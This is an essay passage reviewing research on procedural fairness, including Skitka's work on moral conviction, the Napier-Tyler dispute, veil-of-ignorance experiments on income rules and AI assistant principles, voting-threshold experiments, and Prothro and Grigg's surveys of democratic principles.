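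The Swedish experiments mostly varied which institution made the decision, while Tyler's interviews gave the most weight to how officials behaved. None of the Swedish experiments directly varied whether the decision-makers were honest or respectful. Honesty and respect may affect acceptance more than the choice between a council and a referendum. If they do, a constitution or voting rule can secure only part of the benefit of a fair process, since the rest depends on the people who run it.

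Defenders can also say that fair procedures work slowly, by building trust in authorities. In a third study, Tyler asked the job-training sample about the real Congress. People who thought Congress was neutral felt more obliged to obey federal laws, even ones they disagreed with. Whether its decisions favoured them made no significant difference. Like the Chicago study, this one was correlational, so people who already felt loyal to the government may have been more inclined to see Congress as neutral. The Swedish researchers agree that fair procedures may build trust over time. According to *Favourable outcomes, procedural fairness and political support*, which adapts their design to study support for political authorities, it remains unclear how much process and outcome each affect that support.

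The Norwegian political scientist Sveinung Arnesen and his colleagues have studied features of procedures that the Swedish studies mostly left out. In an experiment published in 2019, they asked Norwegians about an imaginary new referendum on joining the European Union, varying the turnout, the size of the majority and the winning side. All three affected whether people thought the result was legitimate. In another experiment, Arnesen and Yvette Peters found that people more readily accepted decisions made by a group that resembled them or had relevant expertise. Details of a process therefore matter, but a voter can also cite low turnout as a reason to reject a result she dislikes, without having thought about turnout before.

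*AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which all 181 participants received decisions that went against their stated preferences. Some used an interactive visualisation, part of a project on how AI could help ground collective decisions in people's different experiences and beliefs. They saw the decisions as more legitimate than the other participants did, and reported more trust and a better understanding of other people's views. This is encouraging for losers' consent, but the sample was small, and people can see a decision as legitimate without complying with it. Because nobody got the decision they wanted, the experiment also can't show how the gain compares with the effect of getting one's way.

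Not objecting to a decision is even weaker evidence of accepting it. In two survey experiments, Porumbescu and Grimmelikhuijsen (2018, *Linking Decision-Making Procedures to Decision Acceptance and Citizen Voice*) found that people were least inclined to voice opposition when the process was both fair and highly transparent. When it was unfair, more transparency didn't make them more likely to object.

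### From acceptance to agreement on a procedure

A weak effect of process on acceptance doesn't show that people disagree about which process is fair, any more than a strong one shows that they agree. The Swedish experiments report the average effect of using one procedure in place of another. Suppose a share *p* of people think a referendum is the right way to decide, the rest prefer experts, and everyone's acceptance rises by *d* when their preferred procedure is the one in use. The average effect of choosing the referendum is then

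*p* × *d* − (1 − *p*) × *d* = (2*p* − 1) × *d*

If *d* is 0.2 and 60 percent prefer the referendum, the effect is 0.04, about the average in the Swedish experiments. The effect is also 0.04 if everyone prefers the referendum but *d* is only 0.04. The same effect can therefore come from people who care a good deal about procedure but disagree about it, or from people who agree about it but hardly care. If everyone thought both procedures perfectly fair, there would be no effect, even though nobody disagreed about how to decide.

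Tyler came closer to a direct test by checking whether different people use the same standards. In Chicago, he made 64 comparisons to see whether people of different race, sex, age, education, income, politics or prior views of the authorities gave different weight to features such as honesty or voice. Only five comparisons showed a significant difference, about as many as chance would produce. The survey on Congress showed no significant differences by race, sex, age, education, income or ideology. Tyler concluded that Americans largely share a definition of procedural fairness. He contrasted this with a 1987 study by Kenneth Rasinski, which found that liberals and conservatives meant different things by a fair social policy, with liberals stressing equality and conservatives stressing merit.

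The hope for agreement on procedure depends on that contrast, but the two studies used different methods, and the shared standards are general. Two people can give neutrality the same weight and still disagree about whether the Supreme Court is neutral, just as two Canadians can both want a neutral state and disagree about headscarves. We also can't tell from similar weights which body either person would choose to make a decision.

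The standards also varied somewhat with the result, though different kinds of people used much the same ones. People in Chicago who got what they wanted gave politeness and respect for rights more than twice as much weight as people who didn't. Those who did badly put more weight on whether the authorities had tried to be fair and had acted consistently. Tyler interviewed people only after their experience, so he couldn't tell whether the result had changed their standards.

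He would also have had to ask them beforehand. The Swedish vignettes came close, since participants read the list of possible procedures before learning the result. But the researchers' statistical model did not include which procedure each person thought was right.

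## Moral conviction and the limits of fair process

In several studies since about 2000, the American psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues asked people how fair they thought a court or government was before it made a decision, then compared those ratings with the same people's reactions to the decision. She concluded that a fair process matters little to people who see the question as one of right and wrong. If she is right, a fair process helps least in moral disputes, which are the ones people most need a procedure to settle.

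### Moral attitudes and merely strong ones

A *moral conviction* is an attitude that its holder experiences as a matter of right and wrong, not of taste or convention. Someone who supports legal abortion because she might need one some day has a preference, while her neighbour may have a moral conviction that abortion is killing. Researchers often decide in advance which issues are moral, usually counting abortion and leaving out the economy, but Skitka lets the people she studies decide. *The Psychology of Moral Conviction* (Skitka, Hanson and colleagues, 2021) reproduces questionnaires in which people rate, on a five-point scale, how closely their feelings about an issue connect with their core moral beliefs.

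Psychologists had long measured the strength of an attitude by how extreme, important and certain it is. A commuter may be quite sure that her town needs a bypass, and care a great deal, without thinking its opponents are doing wrong. Skitka and Houston (2001), in *When Due Process Is of No Consequence*, use the term *moral mandate* for a strong attitude that also carries moral conviction.

People with moral convictions tend to treat their view as a fact that holds everywhere. In an analysis of 21 issues, Skitka and G. Scott Morgan found that conviction correlated at 0.50 with seeing one's view as objectively true and at 0.44 with seeing it as universally valid, so it accounts for about a quarter of the differences between people on the first measure and a fifth on the second. That may be why votes fail to satisfy them. Hardly anyone would let a referendum settle whether a bridge is safe,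 and a person who thinks it is a fact that headscarf bans are wrong has a similar reason to doubt that a vote can settle the matter.

Some attitude researchers count moral conviction as one more dimension of an attitude's strength. Skitka argues for treating it separately because it still predicts, for example, how far people keep away from their opponents after controlling for the other dimensions. The measure depends entirely on self-report, though, and an angry person may call her view moral because she is angry. Long-term studies that Skitka and colleagues review found that emotion and moral conviction strengthen each other.

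### Why a wrong result can discredit a fair process

Skitka first explained the effect through personal identity, in what she called the value protection model. According to the model, people need to think of themselves as good, and they express this through a few moral positions. A decision against one of those positions threatens their sense of who they are, so they defend it. Skitka and Houston predicted that people would then search their memories for flaws in the procedure until they could call it unfair. They expected people who got the result they thought was right to revise their view of the procedure much less, because they would have little reason to think about it.

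In later work, Skitka put more weight on a simpler idea, that people use the result to check the process. People who don't know the right answer have to judge a court by its procedures, but people who are certain of it can judge the court by whether it reached that answer.

This need not involve defensiveness. Suppose a woman thinks a court has an 80 percent chance of being good, and that good courts reach the right answer 90 percent of the time and bad courts 50 percent of the time. Bayes' rule then gives her trust in the court after it has ruled.

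| How sure she is of the right answer | Trust before | After a ruling she agrees with | After a ruling she disagrees with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| 60 percent sure | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.77 |

If she is certain, a ruling against her lowers her trust from 0.8 to 0.44, since 0.8 × 0.1 / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.44. A ruling in her favour raises it only slightly, an asymmetry that Skitka and Houston predicted. If she has doubts, neither ruling changes her trust much. Two people who trusted the court equally before it ruled on abortion could therefore disagree sharply afterwards about how far to trust it, though both had reasoned sensibly from what they believed. The example assumes that she values a court only for reaching right answers. Someone who also values it for giving everyone a hearing would lose less trust.

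Skitka, Bauman and Mullen (2016), in *Morality and Justice*, argue that how people judge fairness depends on what is at stake. People judge it like economists when money is at stake, like politicians when their standing is, and like theologians when their moral beliefs are. This fits Tyler's findings in Chicago, since few drivers have a moral conviction about a traffic stop. The argument is less helpful for understanding the case of a Muslim teacher in Quebec, who has her salary, her standing and a religious duty at stake at once.

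### Trials, a custody case and a Supreme Court ruling

In their first experiment, Skitka and Houston gave 136 students a newspaper account of a murder case. The accounts varied in whether the defendant was clearly guilty, clearly innocent or possibly either, whether the authorities acted properly, and whether the jury convicted or acquitted. When guilt or innocence was clear, students called it unfair to convict an innocent defendant or acquit a guilty one, whether or not the investigation and trial had been fair. In a second experiment, the defendant was either executed after a fair trial or killed by a vigilante. Students who believed him guilty thought his death equally fair in both cases, and those who believed him innocent thought it equally unfair. The procedure affected their judgments only when his guilt was in doubt.

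This is the clearest contrast in Skitka's research between people who have a firm view of the right outcome and people who don't. But the students knew who had committed the murder, and since a trial exists mainly to find that out, they had little use for one. The result may not carry over to disputes over abortion or religious symbols, where nobody has inside information that the other side would accept.

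In *Do the Means Always Justify the Ends*, Skitka (2002) asked people about their views on abortion, civil rights and immigration, and about the fairness of the Supreme Court and of state referendums. Before any decision threatened their position, people with moral mandates thought these institutions were as fair as other people did. When she then presented a possible decision against their position, the strength of their mandate predicted how fair they thought the procedure and outcome were, whether they would accept the decision and how outraged they were. Their earlier ratings of the institution did not predict these reactions.

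Moral commitments don't seem to divide people about the Supreme Court in general, which is encouraging for procedural agreement, but they may divide people about the Court's role in deciding a particular question. In a survey of 727 American adults, those with stronger moral convictions about physician-assisted suicide trusted the Court less to decide that issue.

Skitka and Elizabeth Mullen studied a real dispute over Elián González, a five-year-old Cuban boy whose mother drowned while bringing him to the United States. His relatives in Miami wanted to keep him, and his father wanted him back in Cuba. In 2000, after months of negotiation, federal agents took him from the relatives' house in a predawn raid, and some weeks later he went home with his father. Skitka and Mullen surveyed a national random sample several weeks before the raid, just after it and on the day he left. The strength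 of people's moral mandates best predicted whether they later thought the procedure and outcome fair and accepted the decision. Adding their pre-raid opinions of the government's handling of the case did not significantly improve the prediction.

For a 2009 article, Skitka, Christopher Bauman and Brad Lytle studied reactions to *Gonzales v. Oregon* (2006), a Supreme Court ruling about who decides. It left states free to let doctors help terminally ill patients die, without saying whether that was right. Skitka and colleagues reported that opponents with strong moral convictions thought the decision unfair and not binding, while supporters with equally strong convictions thought it fair and binding, regardless of how legitimate either group had considered the Court beforehand. The strength of people's religious convictions didn't explain the pattern. Hanson and others later replicated the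 result with the 2015 ruling on same-sex marriage, which took a question away from the states instead of leaving it to them.

These surveys can't separate a court's procedure from everything else people know about it, but an experiment can. In *Moral spillovers*, Mullen and Nadler (2008) had students read about a doctor on trial for an illegal late abortion. The trial was fair in some versions, while in others the prosecutor broke a gag order, the jury was packed with the doctor's opponents and the judge stopped him from making a closing statement. The table gives the students' willingness to accept the verdict, on a scale from −3 to 3.

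| Students' view of abortion | Doctor acquitted | Doctor convicted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-choice moral mandate | 2.07 | −0.58 | 2.65 |
| No moral mandate | 0.74 | 0.21 | 0.53 |

The verdict mattered five times as much to students with a moral mandate as to the others. Those who read a verdict that went against their convictions were also more likely to keep a pen the researchers had lent them.

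But the fairness of the trial had no significant effect on acceptance among students with or without a mandate, so Mullen and Nadler can't show that moral conviction weakened the effect of a fair process. The experiment may have been too small to detect an effect, with about 14 students for each combination of view, trial and verdict. Procedure also had small effects in the Swedish experiments, which didn't sort people by conviction. Fair process may do little for most people on public issues, in which case moral conviction matters mainly because it makes losing harder to accept.

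The students did recognise a fair trial, rating it two points higher on a seven-point scale than the rigged one. Bauman and Skitka let only some people have a say in how a group divided a donation to a charity whose aims fitted or offended their views on abortion. People thought having a say was fairer, but among those with strong moral convictions, only the charity's aims affected whether they thought the decision fair. Both results suggest that people with moral convictions can agree with others about what makes a process fair and still reject its outcome.

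### The dispute with Napier and Tyler

In *Does Moral Conviction Really Override Concerns About Procedural Justice?*, Napier and Tyler (2008) reanalyzed Skitka's data and objected above all to her statement that for people with a moral mandate, "any means justifies the mandated end". They concluded that people's judgments of procedure consistently influenced their reactions, even when a decision threatened their mandates.

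Napier and Tyler found something odd in the published correlations from the 2002 study. People's mandates on abortion and immigration accounted for 30 percent of the variation in how fair they thought a decision granting rights to gay people. Mandates on abortion and gay rights together accounted for 70 percent. Napier and Tyler suspected that the questions about outcome fairness and moral mandates measured much the same thing, so that one partly predicted the other by definition. People without a mandate should have shown the ordinary fair process effect, but their earlier ratings of the institution were almost unrelated to their later ratings of the outcome.

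Having lost confidence in that measure, they examined only people's ratings of the procedure's fairness after the threatening decision, and found that earlier ratings did predict these. They called the restriction "a clear limitation" and relied on the González data to make up for it. In those data, people's pre-raid views of how the government was handling the case predicted every later measure, including how fair they thought the outcome was, and moral mandates did not alter the effect.

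Skitka and Mullen (2008), in *Moral Convictions Often Override Concerns About Procedural Fairness*, conceded that earlier views of a procedure sometimes predict later ones, even among people with strong moral convictions. But they maintained that views of the procedure formed before a decision have little or no effect on whether such people accept the outcome or think it fair. They also criticised Napier and Tyler for using fairness ratings given after a decision to explain whether people accepted it, arguing that a cause has to come before its effect.

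Winning made a process look fairer in the Swedish experiments, and a numerical example shows why the timing of the question then matters. Let *W* be 1 for people whose side won and −1 for people whose side lost, with equal numbers of each. Let *B* be how fair each person thought the process before the decision, with a variance of 1 and no connection to *W*. Suppose that the process has no influence at all on acceptance, but that the result colours people's later view of it:

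Fairness rated afterwards = 0.5 × *B* + 0.5 × *W*

Acceptance = 0.6 × *W*

Predicting acceptance from the later ratings gives a slope of (0.5 × 0.6) / (0.25 + 0.25) = 0.6, which looks like a powerful effect of fair process, while the earlier ratings give the correct slope of zero. Adding *W*, how much each person cared about the result, to the analysis would remove the false effect, but only if it were measured exactly. A few questionnaire items can't do that.

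Earlier ratings can mislead in the opposite direction, because people give them before most of the process has happened. Someone who approved of the government's patient handling of the González case in March might have objected to the raid in April purely because armed agents entered a family's home. Her objection would be about procedure, but her March rating couldn't reflect it, so an analyst would attribute it to something else. Ratings therefore tend to understate the influence of process when people give them before a decision and overstate it when they give them afterward.

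Skitka has the better case on decision acceptance. The only evidence in the exchange that people's earlier views of the process do much to reconcile them to a decision they think immoral comes from regressions on the González data. Only 17.3 percent of that sample had a moral mandate against sending the boy back, compared with 37.5 percent who had one in favour. A test of whether process works differently for the morally aggrieved depends on that smaller group, so failing to find a difference isn't strong evidence that there is none.

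Napier and Tyler are right that "any means" was an exaggeration. Their finding about later views of the procedure also bears on whether people who called a procedure right still call it right after losing, which neither side stressed. Both sides accept that some of the earlier judgment can survive. Skitka's surveys show that moral conviction predicts the later judgment better than the earlier one does, so only part of the earlier judgment survives, and how much survives on a given issue remains unclear.

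### Asking groups to agree on a procedure

All of this research measured how people react to a procedure somebody else had chosen. Skitka also tested whether people who disagree about a moral issue can choose a procedure together, as the hope for procedural agreement requires. The plan for the experiment is in the summary of a project she proposed to the US National Science Foundation, which appears on Grantome, a database of research grants.

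Small groups of college students had to agree on a fair way to decide an issue. In some groups the members agreed about the issue, and in others they disagreed. They had a moral mandate on the issue, a strong attitude without a mandate, or neither. A group could stop when every member accepted a procedure as binding, when all agreed that they would never find one, or when an hour had passed.

The comparison with strong but nonmoral attitudes is the best feature of the design. Members of any divided group have a reason to prefer the procedure that favours their own side, as the 100 voters did when they chose among voting rules. If that were the only obstacle to agreeing on a procedure, groups divided over a bypass would have as much trouble as groups divided over abortion. Any extra trouble over abortion would have to come from moral conviction or something that accompanies it.

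In a 2005 paper on whether moral conviction is more than another kind of attitude strength, Skitka, Bauman and Edward Sargis reported that stronger moral conviction made groups less able to find a procedure for resolving their disagreement. Members of groups divided over a moral issue also showed less goodwill and cooperated less. So the people who most needed a procedure, because they disagreed about values, had the most trouble agreeing on one, which is close to the opposite of what Hampshire expected.

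The unanimity rule magnifies differences in how readily individuals accept a procedure. If each of five people independently accepts a proposed procedure with probability *q*, the chance that all five accept it is *q*⁵, which is 0.59 when *q* is 0.9 and only 0.17 when *q* is 0.7. Because one member can block agreement, a large gap in how often groups agree may reflect a fairly small gap in how many people accept a given procedure. Countries seldom need everyone's consent to choose a procedure.

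The participants were also students, and a campus may not contain the full range of moral opinion. Mullen and Nadler tried hard to recruit students with a moral mandate against abortion but found too few to analyse, so they excluded the 20 they had. A parliament might do better than students who meet for an hour, because its members have a history together, institutions to fall back on and constituents waiting for a settlement. On the other hand, the students should have found it easier to compromise than a parliament would, because nothing they agreed on would change the law on abortion.

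More recent research suggests that people with moral convictions are poor bargainers in general. Skitka and colleagues describe Timothy Ryan's finding that people who moralise a political issue think less of compromises on it and give less support to candidates who are willing to negotiate. Andrew Delton and others turned political issues into economic games and found that players with moral convictions bargained more aggressively against opponents they thought disagreed with them. This reluctance to compromise may also affect talks about procedure, since accepting a procedure that might produce the wrong outcome is itself a compromise.

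Groups can sometimes agree on a moral issue without first settling on a procedure. *Reaching Consensus in Polarized Moral Debates* (Navajas, Álvarez Heduan et al., 2019) reports two large experiments in which small groups discussed whether controversial actions, such as some abortions, were acceptable. The groups that reached consensus tended to include someone who held a moderate view with high confidence, and the pattern of answers suggests that these people acted as mediators. If one person rates an action entirely acceptable and another entirely unacceptable, a third can propose a rating in between, but it is harder to find a midpoint between letting a court decide and holding a referendum. However, the groups only had to agree on a judgment and did not have to live under a law based on it.

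## Experiments in which groups choose their own decision rule

In the 1980s, small groups of students in Canada, the United States and Poland chose a rule for sharing income and were then paid according to it. Rawls and Harsanyi had each worked out alone what people would choose behind a veil of ignorance, and reached different answers. Frohlich and Oppenheimer (1992) argued in *Choosing Justice* that real people talking to each other would be a better guide. Nearly every group reached agreement, but they agreed on a substantive principle, and the experimenters had picked the procedure. In a later experiment, people chose a voting rule instead and agreed much less.

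### A floor under everyone's income

Each student began by studying four principles for judging income distributions. The table shows the incomes each principle would produce in one of the practice problems, and how many of the 81 groups that made a choice adopted that principle.

| Principle | Lowest income | Highest income | Groups that chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the lowest income as high as possible (Rawls) | $15,000 | $21,000 | 1 |
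| Make the average as high as possible (Harsanyi) | $12,000 | $32,000 | 10 |
| Highest average with a floor of $14,000 | $14,000 | $31,000 | about 60 |
| Highest average with at most $15,000 between top and bottom | $13,000 | $28,000 | about 10 |

Students knew they would be randomly assigned to one of five income classes. In the practice problems, they earned a dollar for every $10,000 of income. Each group of five then discussed the principles, for about 25 minutes on average, and in most of the experiments could adopt one only by a unanimous secret ballot. If a group did not adopt a principle, the experimenters picked a distribution for it at random.

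Only seven of the 83 groups that needed unanimity failed to agree, all of them in Warsaw, where the experimenters had mistakenly asked groups to vote after five minutes and stopped at the first impasse. Students usually wanted a floor on income because they didn't want anyone to go hungry, and no ceiling because they wanted people to have a reason to work. Poland still had a communist government, yet the Polish groups favoured the floor much as the North American ones did.

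The probability that two groups chose the same principle is just under 0.6. With four options, that is about 45 percent of the way from random choice to complete agreement, far above the figures for religious symbols or the notwithstanding clause in Canada. But requiring unanimity probably made the groups look more alike than their members were, since a student with a few dollars at stake had little reason to hold out.

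The principle also does not specify how high the floor should be. The average floor that groups chose was about $11,000 a year in North America and nearly $20,000 in Poland. Groups at the same university also disagreed. In Maryland the standard deviation was $3,900, more than a third of the average. As with neutrality in Quebec, people agreed more on the general idea than on the details.

### Keeping the rule after paying for it

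Some groups went on to work under the rule they had chosen. They corrected spelling mistakes in passages by the sociologist Talcott Parsons, and a student who found ten errors in a passage earned $13. The experimenters then taxed the higher earners to bring anyone below the income floor up to it. This happened three times, and each time the students ranked the principles again.

Frohlich and Oppenheimer compared eleven groups that had chosen a floor with ten on which they had imposed one. Of these 105 students, 68 ranked the floor principle first before starting work and 66 at the end. Only 13 changed their first choice. Neither the students who paid the taxes nor those who received the money turned against the principle in significant numbers.

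This directly tests whether people keep their view of a rule once it costs them something, and support for the rule held up. The figures overstate its popularity, though, because the eleven groups were included for having chosen the floor. Even so, the chance that two students picked at random from the 105 ranked the same principle first was only 0.47 before the work and 0.46 after it, so individuals were more divided than the groups' decisions suggest.

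Choosing the rule also made people a little happier with it. Before the work began, average satisfaction was 3.94 among students who had chosen their principle and 3.33 among those who had the floor imposed on them. By the end the averages were 3.90 and 3.60, and the difference was no longer significant. But in the imposed groups, 15 students answered at the start and 42 at the end, so part of the change may come from who answered.

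The decision rule the experimenters chose may also have affected students' confidence in their rankings, which rose after unanimous group decisions but not after majority ones. Only 25 students were in the majority-rule groups, too few to establish whether unanimity caused the rise.

### Other choices behind a veil

Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019), in *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning favors the greater good*, ran seven experiments with more than 6,000 participants. Some participants first imagined having an equal chance of being anyone affected by a decision, and said what they would want for themselves. Then they judged the decision in the ordinary way, as did a control group that had skipped the exercise. In one dilemma, a bystander can save five people from a runaway trolley by pushing a sixth person into its path. Someone equally likely to be any of the six has a five in six chance of living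 if the bystander pushes, and participants who had done the exercise were more willing to approve of pushing. Huang and colleagues found similar shifts for a medical dilemma, a real donation to charity and a policy on self-driving cars.

In *Veil-of-Ignorance Reasoning Mitigates Self-Serving Bias*, Huang, Bernhard and colleagues used the same method with samples of 414 and 1,276 people. Participants considered a hospital with one ventilator left and two patients, a 65-year-old who arrived first and a 25-year-old who arrived moments later. Either would live to 80 if saved. Older participants tended to oppose giving the ventilator to the younger patient, but the veil-of-ignorance exercise reversed their view.

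"First come, first served" is a procedure, while saving the most years of life is a substantive principle. The veil made people less likely to choose the procedure. Harsanyi's chooser would also save the younger patient, who would gain 55 years of life rather than the older patient's 15. Rawls's chooser probably would too, since dying at 25 is the worst outcome either patient could face. The dilemma therefore can't show whether Harsanyi or Rawls better predicted people's reasoning.

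*Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) reports five online studies in which 2,508 participants harvested trees in groups of four. Participants chose whether their group's AI assistant should help the worst-off members or gather as many trees as possible. Some knew whether they had a good field or a poor one when they chose, and others didn't.

In four of the five studies, participants behind the veil of ignorance were significantly more likely to choose help for the worst-off. In the largest study of the basic task, the veil multiplied the odds of that choice by 2.6. If half of the participants who knew their position had made that choice, 72 percent of those behind the veil would have, and the chance that two people agreed would rise from 0.50 to 0.60.

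Participants then learned that they had a new field and said which principle they would choose for another round. The next table covers those who had benefited from their original choice but would do better in the new field by switching principles.

| Original choice | Repeated it after choosing behind the veil | Repeated it after choosing with full knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Help the worst-off | 66% | 30% |
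| Gather the most trees | 29% | 33% |

Among participants who had chosen to help the worst-off, 70 percent of those who had known their position from the start switched when switching would have paid them more, compared with 34 percent of those who had chosen behind the veil. The veil seems to have halved the effect of self-interest on support for that principle, though some of those who switched may have had other reasons. It had no such effect for the other principle. The extra round was hypothetical, so refusing to switch cost participants no money.

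Weidinger and colleagues think the veil works mainly by making people think about fairness. In the first study, whether participants mentioned fairness when explaining their choice accounted for 51 percent of the variation in choices behind the veil. Attitudes to risk accounted for 6.5 percent, and political orientation for at most 2.5 percent. But participants gave their explanations after choosing, and someone who has just chosen to help the disadvantaged will naturally call that fair, so the 51 percent partly reflects the choice itself. When the researchers replaced the descriptions of the principles with the labels "Principle A" and "Principle B", the veil had no significant effect on choices, so some of its influence may depend on the wording.

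The weak role of politics gives some hope that opponents can agree, but it is less clear what they would agree on. Rawls's principle came last among Frohlich and Oppenheimer's groups, while its closest equivalent won a majority behind the veil in the tree-harvesting experiment. This is probably because the tree harvesters had only two options, so someone who wanted a guaranteed minimum and the largest total after that had to give up one of them. Weidinger and colleagues recommend testing such mixed principles.

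### Choosing how many votes a change needs

All these participants more or less agreed about who should get what. In *Preventing the Tyranny of the Majority*, Engelmann, Grüner and colleagues (2017) asked 130 people at a laboratory in Nuremberg how many votes, from one to five, a group of five should need to adopt a change. The change might, for example, give each member a two-thirds chance of gaining €2 and a one-third chance of losing €5. Participants answered for 21 sets of gains and losses before learning whether they would gain or lose. For three of the sets, the experimenters drew one member's answer at random as the rule, told each member their own gain or loss, and held the vote.

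The threshold that earns the group most depends on the average gain *G* of those who gain and the average loss *L* of those who lose. In a group of *n* people, the change is worth making if the number of gainers is at least

*n* × *L* / (*L* + *G*)

In the example this is 5 × 5 / 7, or about 3.6, so the change should need four votes. The chance of gaining doesn't enter the formula, because the vote reveals how many people gain. Participants were choosing behind Buchanan's veil of uncertainty. The euro amounts also fixed how much worse a loss was than a gain, which people could still disagree about in the earlier five-person example. Participants could still differ in their attitudes to risk, but otherwise they had little to disagree about except what each threshold would do.

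| Votes that would earn most | Chose 1 | Chose 2 | Chose 3 | Chose 4 | Chose 5 | Chance that two choices match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 25% | 17% | 8% | 11% | 0.26 |
| 2 | 24% | 27% | 24% | 15% | 9% | 0.22 |
| 3 | 11% | 20% | 35% | 19% | 15% | 0.23 |
| 4 | 9% | 11% | 22% | 24% | 33% | 0.24 |
| 5 | 10% | 9% | 13% | 21% | 48% | 0.31 |

Two people choosing thresholds at random would match 20 percent of the time, so participants were only 2 to 14 percent of the way from chance to complete agreement. Each row pools three to five problems, and agreement on a single problem may have been somewhat higher. Participants also chose alone, whereas Frohlich and Oppenheimer's students talked first. But agreement was much higher on the substantive principle than on the thresholds.

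Most participants correctly chose higher thresholds when losses were larger than gains, but they didn't adjust them enough. The average choice was 2.3 votes when one was best and 3.9 when five were best. If everyone had voted selfishly, as people mostly did, the groups would have lost more than a third of their possible earnings. Only one of the 130 participants chose the best threshold every time. People also raised the threshold when losses became more likely, although the likelihood of losses doesn't affect which threshold is best. In Vanberg and Buchanan's terms, the participants had the same interests but different theories about how the rules would work.

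Engelmann and colleagues say that people were reluctant to choose the extreme thresholds of one and five votes, and that 73 percent of participants never did. The second claim is inconsistent with their own table, in which those two thresholds make up about 40 percent of all proposals. The other 27 percent of participants could not have made that many.

Participants showed little attachment to majority rule. Only five of the 130 chose it for more than half of the problems, and it got just 35 percent of the choices even when it was the best threshold. This is evidence against the idea that people treat majority rule as the default, at least in small groups playing for money.

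Agreement about outcomes was about as low as agreement about thresholds. Each member's chance of gaining was always one-third, one-half or two-thirds, so two members who voted for their own interests would want the same result 50 or 56 percent of the time. After correcting for the number of options, that is 0 or 11 percent of the way to complete agreement. However, the experimenters set those chances, so the comparison does not show how much people's real opinions on outcomes differ.

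If participants had known their stakes and cared only about themselves, gainers would have wanted one vote to be enough and losers would have wanted unanimity. Where two-thirds gain, two members would then choose the same threshold 56 percent of the time, far more often than people did behind the veil. But this measure counts only identical answers, so two opposed camps get a higher score than five scattered groups. The distance between answers is a better measure here. The selfish choices would be about 1.8 votes apart on average, compared with about 1.4 for the actual choices in the problems where four votes were best. Uncertainty seems to have removed the opposed camps without bringing people to one rule.

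People who know their stakes don't always choose selfishly. Engelmann and Grüner ran a separate experiment in which participants chose thresholds after learning what they stood to gain or lose. Engelmann and colleagues report that concern for the group's total earnings led some participants to choose rules that didn't favour them. Weber studied how people choose voting rules for representatives of groups, but every gain and loss in his experiment was the same size, so he couldn't test whether people protect a minority with more to lose.

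Experiments in which a whole group chooses its own voting rule are rarer still. The economists Hoffer and Niederjohn know of only one earlier experiment, which offered a choice between simple majority and unanimity. In their experiment, groups could choose anything from a leader deciding alone to unanimous agreement.

### Paying for one procedure over another

In Buchanan and Tullock's theory, people choosing a rule care only about what it will bring them. Chlaß, Güth and Miettinen (2019), in *Purely Procedural Preferences*, tested whether people still care about a procedure when it makes no difference to the result.

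Two people share €6. One of them, the proposer, either splits the money equally or gives the other person, the responder, nine-tenths of it. The researchers compared three procedures:

- The responder can agree or disagree, but the proposal takes effect anyway.
- The responder accepts or rejects without seeing the proposal.
- The responder sees the proposal and then accepts or rejects it.

If the responder rejects a proposal, both people get nothing. Both proposals give the responder at least half the money, so he has no reason to reject either, and all three procedures should lead to the same result. Participants made choices in both roles, said what they expected the other person to do, and then either chose between two of the procedures or let a fair coin flip decide.

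Participants paid to have one procedure instead of the other even when their own choices and expectations implied that both would give the same result. Most often they paid to avoid a coin flip that might have given them the third procedure, in which the responder sees the proposal. They seem to have valued simplicity, and some preferred to remove a veto that would not have changed the result.

This supports Solum's view that people care about a procedure for more than its results. It gives less support to the idea that such people will agree, because the same ideal of equal rights led participants to different procedures. Chlaß and colleagues also gave participants a test of moral reasoning, and those who appealed more to equal rights were more likely to prefer either the second procedure, which gives both people the same power to decide, or the third, which gives both full information,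 over a coin flip between the two.

The coin flip decided only which procedure to use, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would rather flip a coin than vote on the money itself.

### Small stakes and short-lived groups

The participants in these experiments had little to lose, which makes agreement easier. The bonus for harvesting trees was at most £1.50, and people in the Nuremberg laboratory left with between €3 and €27. To address this, Frohlich and Oppenheimer gave some groups a $40 credit that they could lose, but they admit that no payment they could afford would be comparable to a lifetime's income.

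One of their groups agreed to split all its earnings equally, reasoning that its members all had the same time and none of them could have prepared. "If there were fifty million of us, there's no way I'd agree to it," one said. The others also thought they would never choose this rule for a larger society.

Students probably also agree more easily than a whole country would, since most are young and expect to do well. A veil of ignorance in a laboratory can't remove that expectation. One student argued against redistribution because he planned to be "making a hell of a lot of money" after age fifty. The online participants in the AI studies varied more in age, but all lived in Britain.

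These voting experiments also had no lasting minorities. Chance or a short task decided who lost, and nobody arrived knowing that the rule would go against them every time. The experiments did not involve moral convictions like those that kept Skitka's student groups from agreeing on a procedure. A harder test would have a group of five make a long series of decisions in which the same two members always lose, and ask all five at intervals whether they would keep their voting threshold.

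## Surveys of what people want from political procedures

Participants in laboratory experiments choose rules that apply for an afternoon, with a few euros at stake. Researchers can use surveys to ask far more people about the procedures they live under, such as the rules on who may vote or hold office and when a question should go to a referendum. In the 1950s, political scientists began to check whether citizens of a democracy agree on such procedures, because many theorists believed that no democracy could last without that agreement.

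### Near-unanimity, until the details

Prothro and Grigg (1960), in *Fundamental Principles of Democracy*, interviewed one percent of the registered voters in two university towns, Ann Arbor, Michigan, and Tallahassee, Florida. The voters first heard five general statements, for example that every citizen should have an equal chance to influence government policy and that the minority should be free to criticise majority decisions. Agreement ranged from 94.7 to 98.0 percent and hardly varied with education, income, age or party.

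The interviewers also read out ten specific statements that Prothro and Grigg had derived from the general ones. Agreement didn't reach 90 percent on any of them in either town, and on six of the ten both towns were closer to an even split than to unanimity. Majorities in both towns thought people should not let a legally elected Communist mayor take office. Majorities also wanted only taxpayers to vote in referendums on tax-supported projects, although nearly all the same voters had just endorsed equal influence for every citizen.

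The chance that two voters gave the same answer was between 0.90 and 0.96 for the general statements, but at most 0.63 for the six most divisive specific ones. After correcting for the number of options, agreement on the general statements was 80 to 92 percent of the way from random answering to complete agreement, compared with no more than 25 percent for those six. All fifteen statements concern procedure, so agreement fell because the specific statements added detail, some of it about who would benefit. Prothro and Grigg inferred that voters who refused Communists a platform were reacting to Communists and did not oppose free speech in general.

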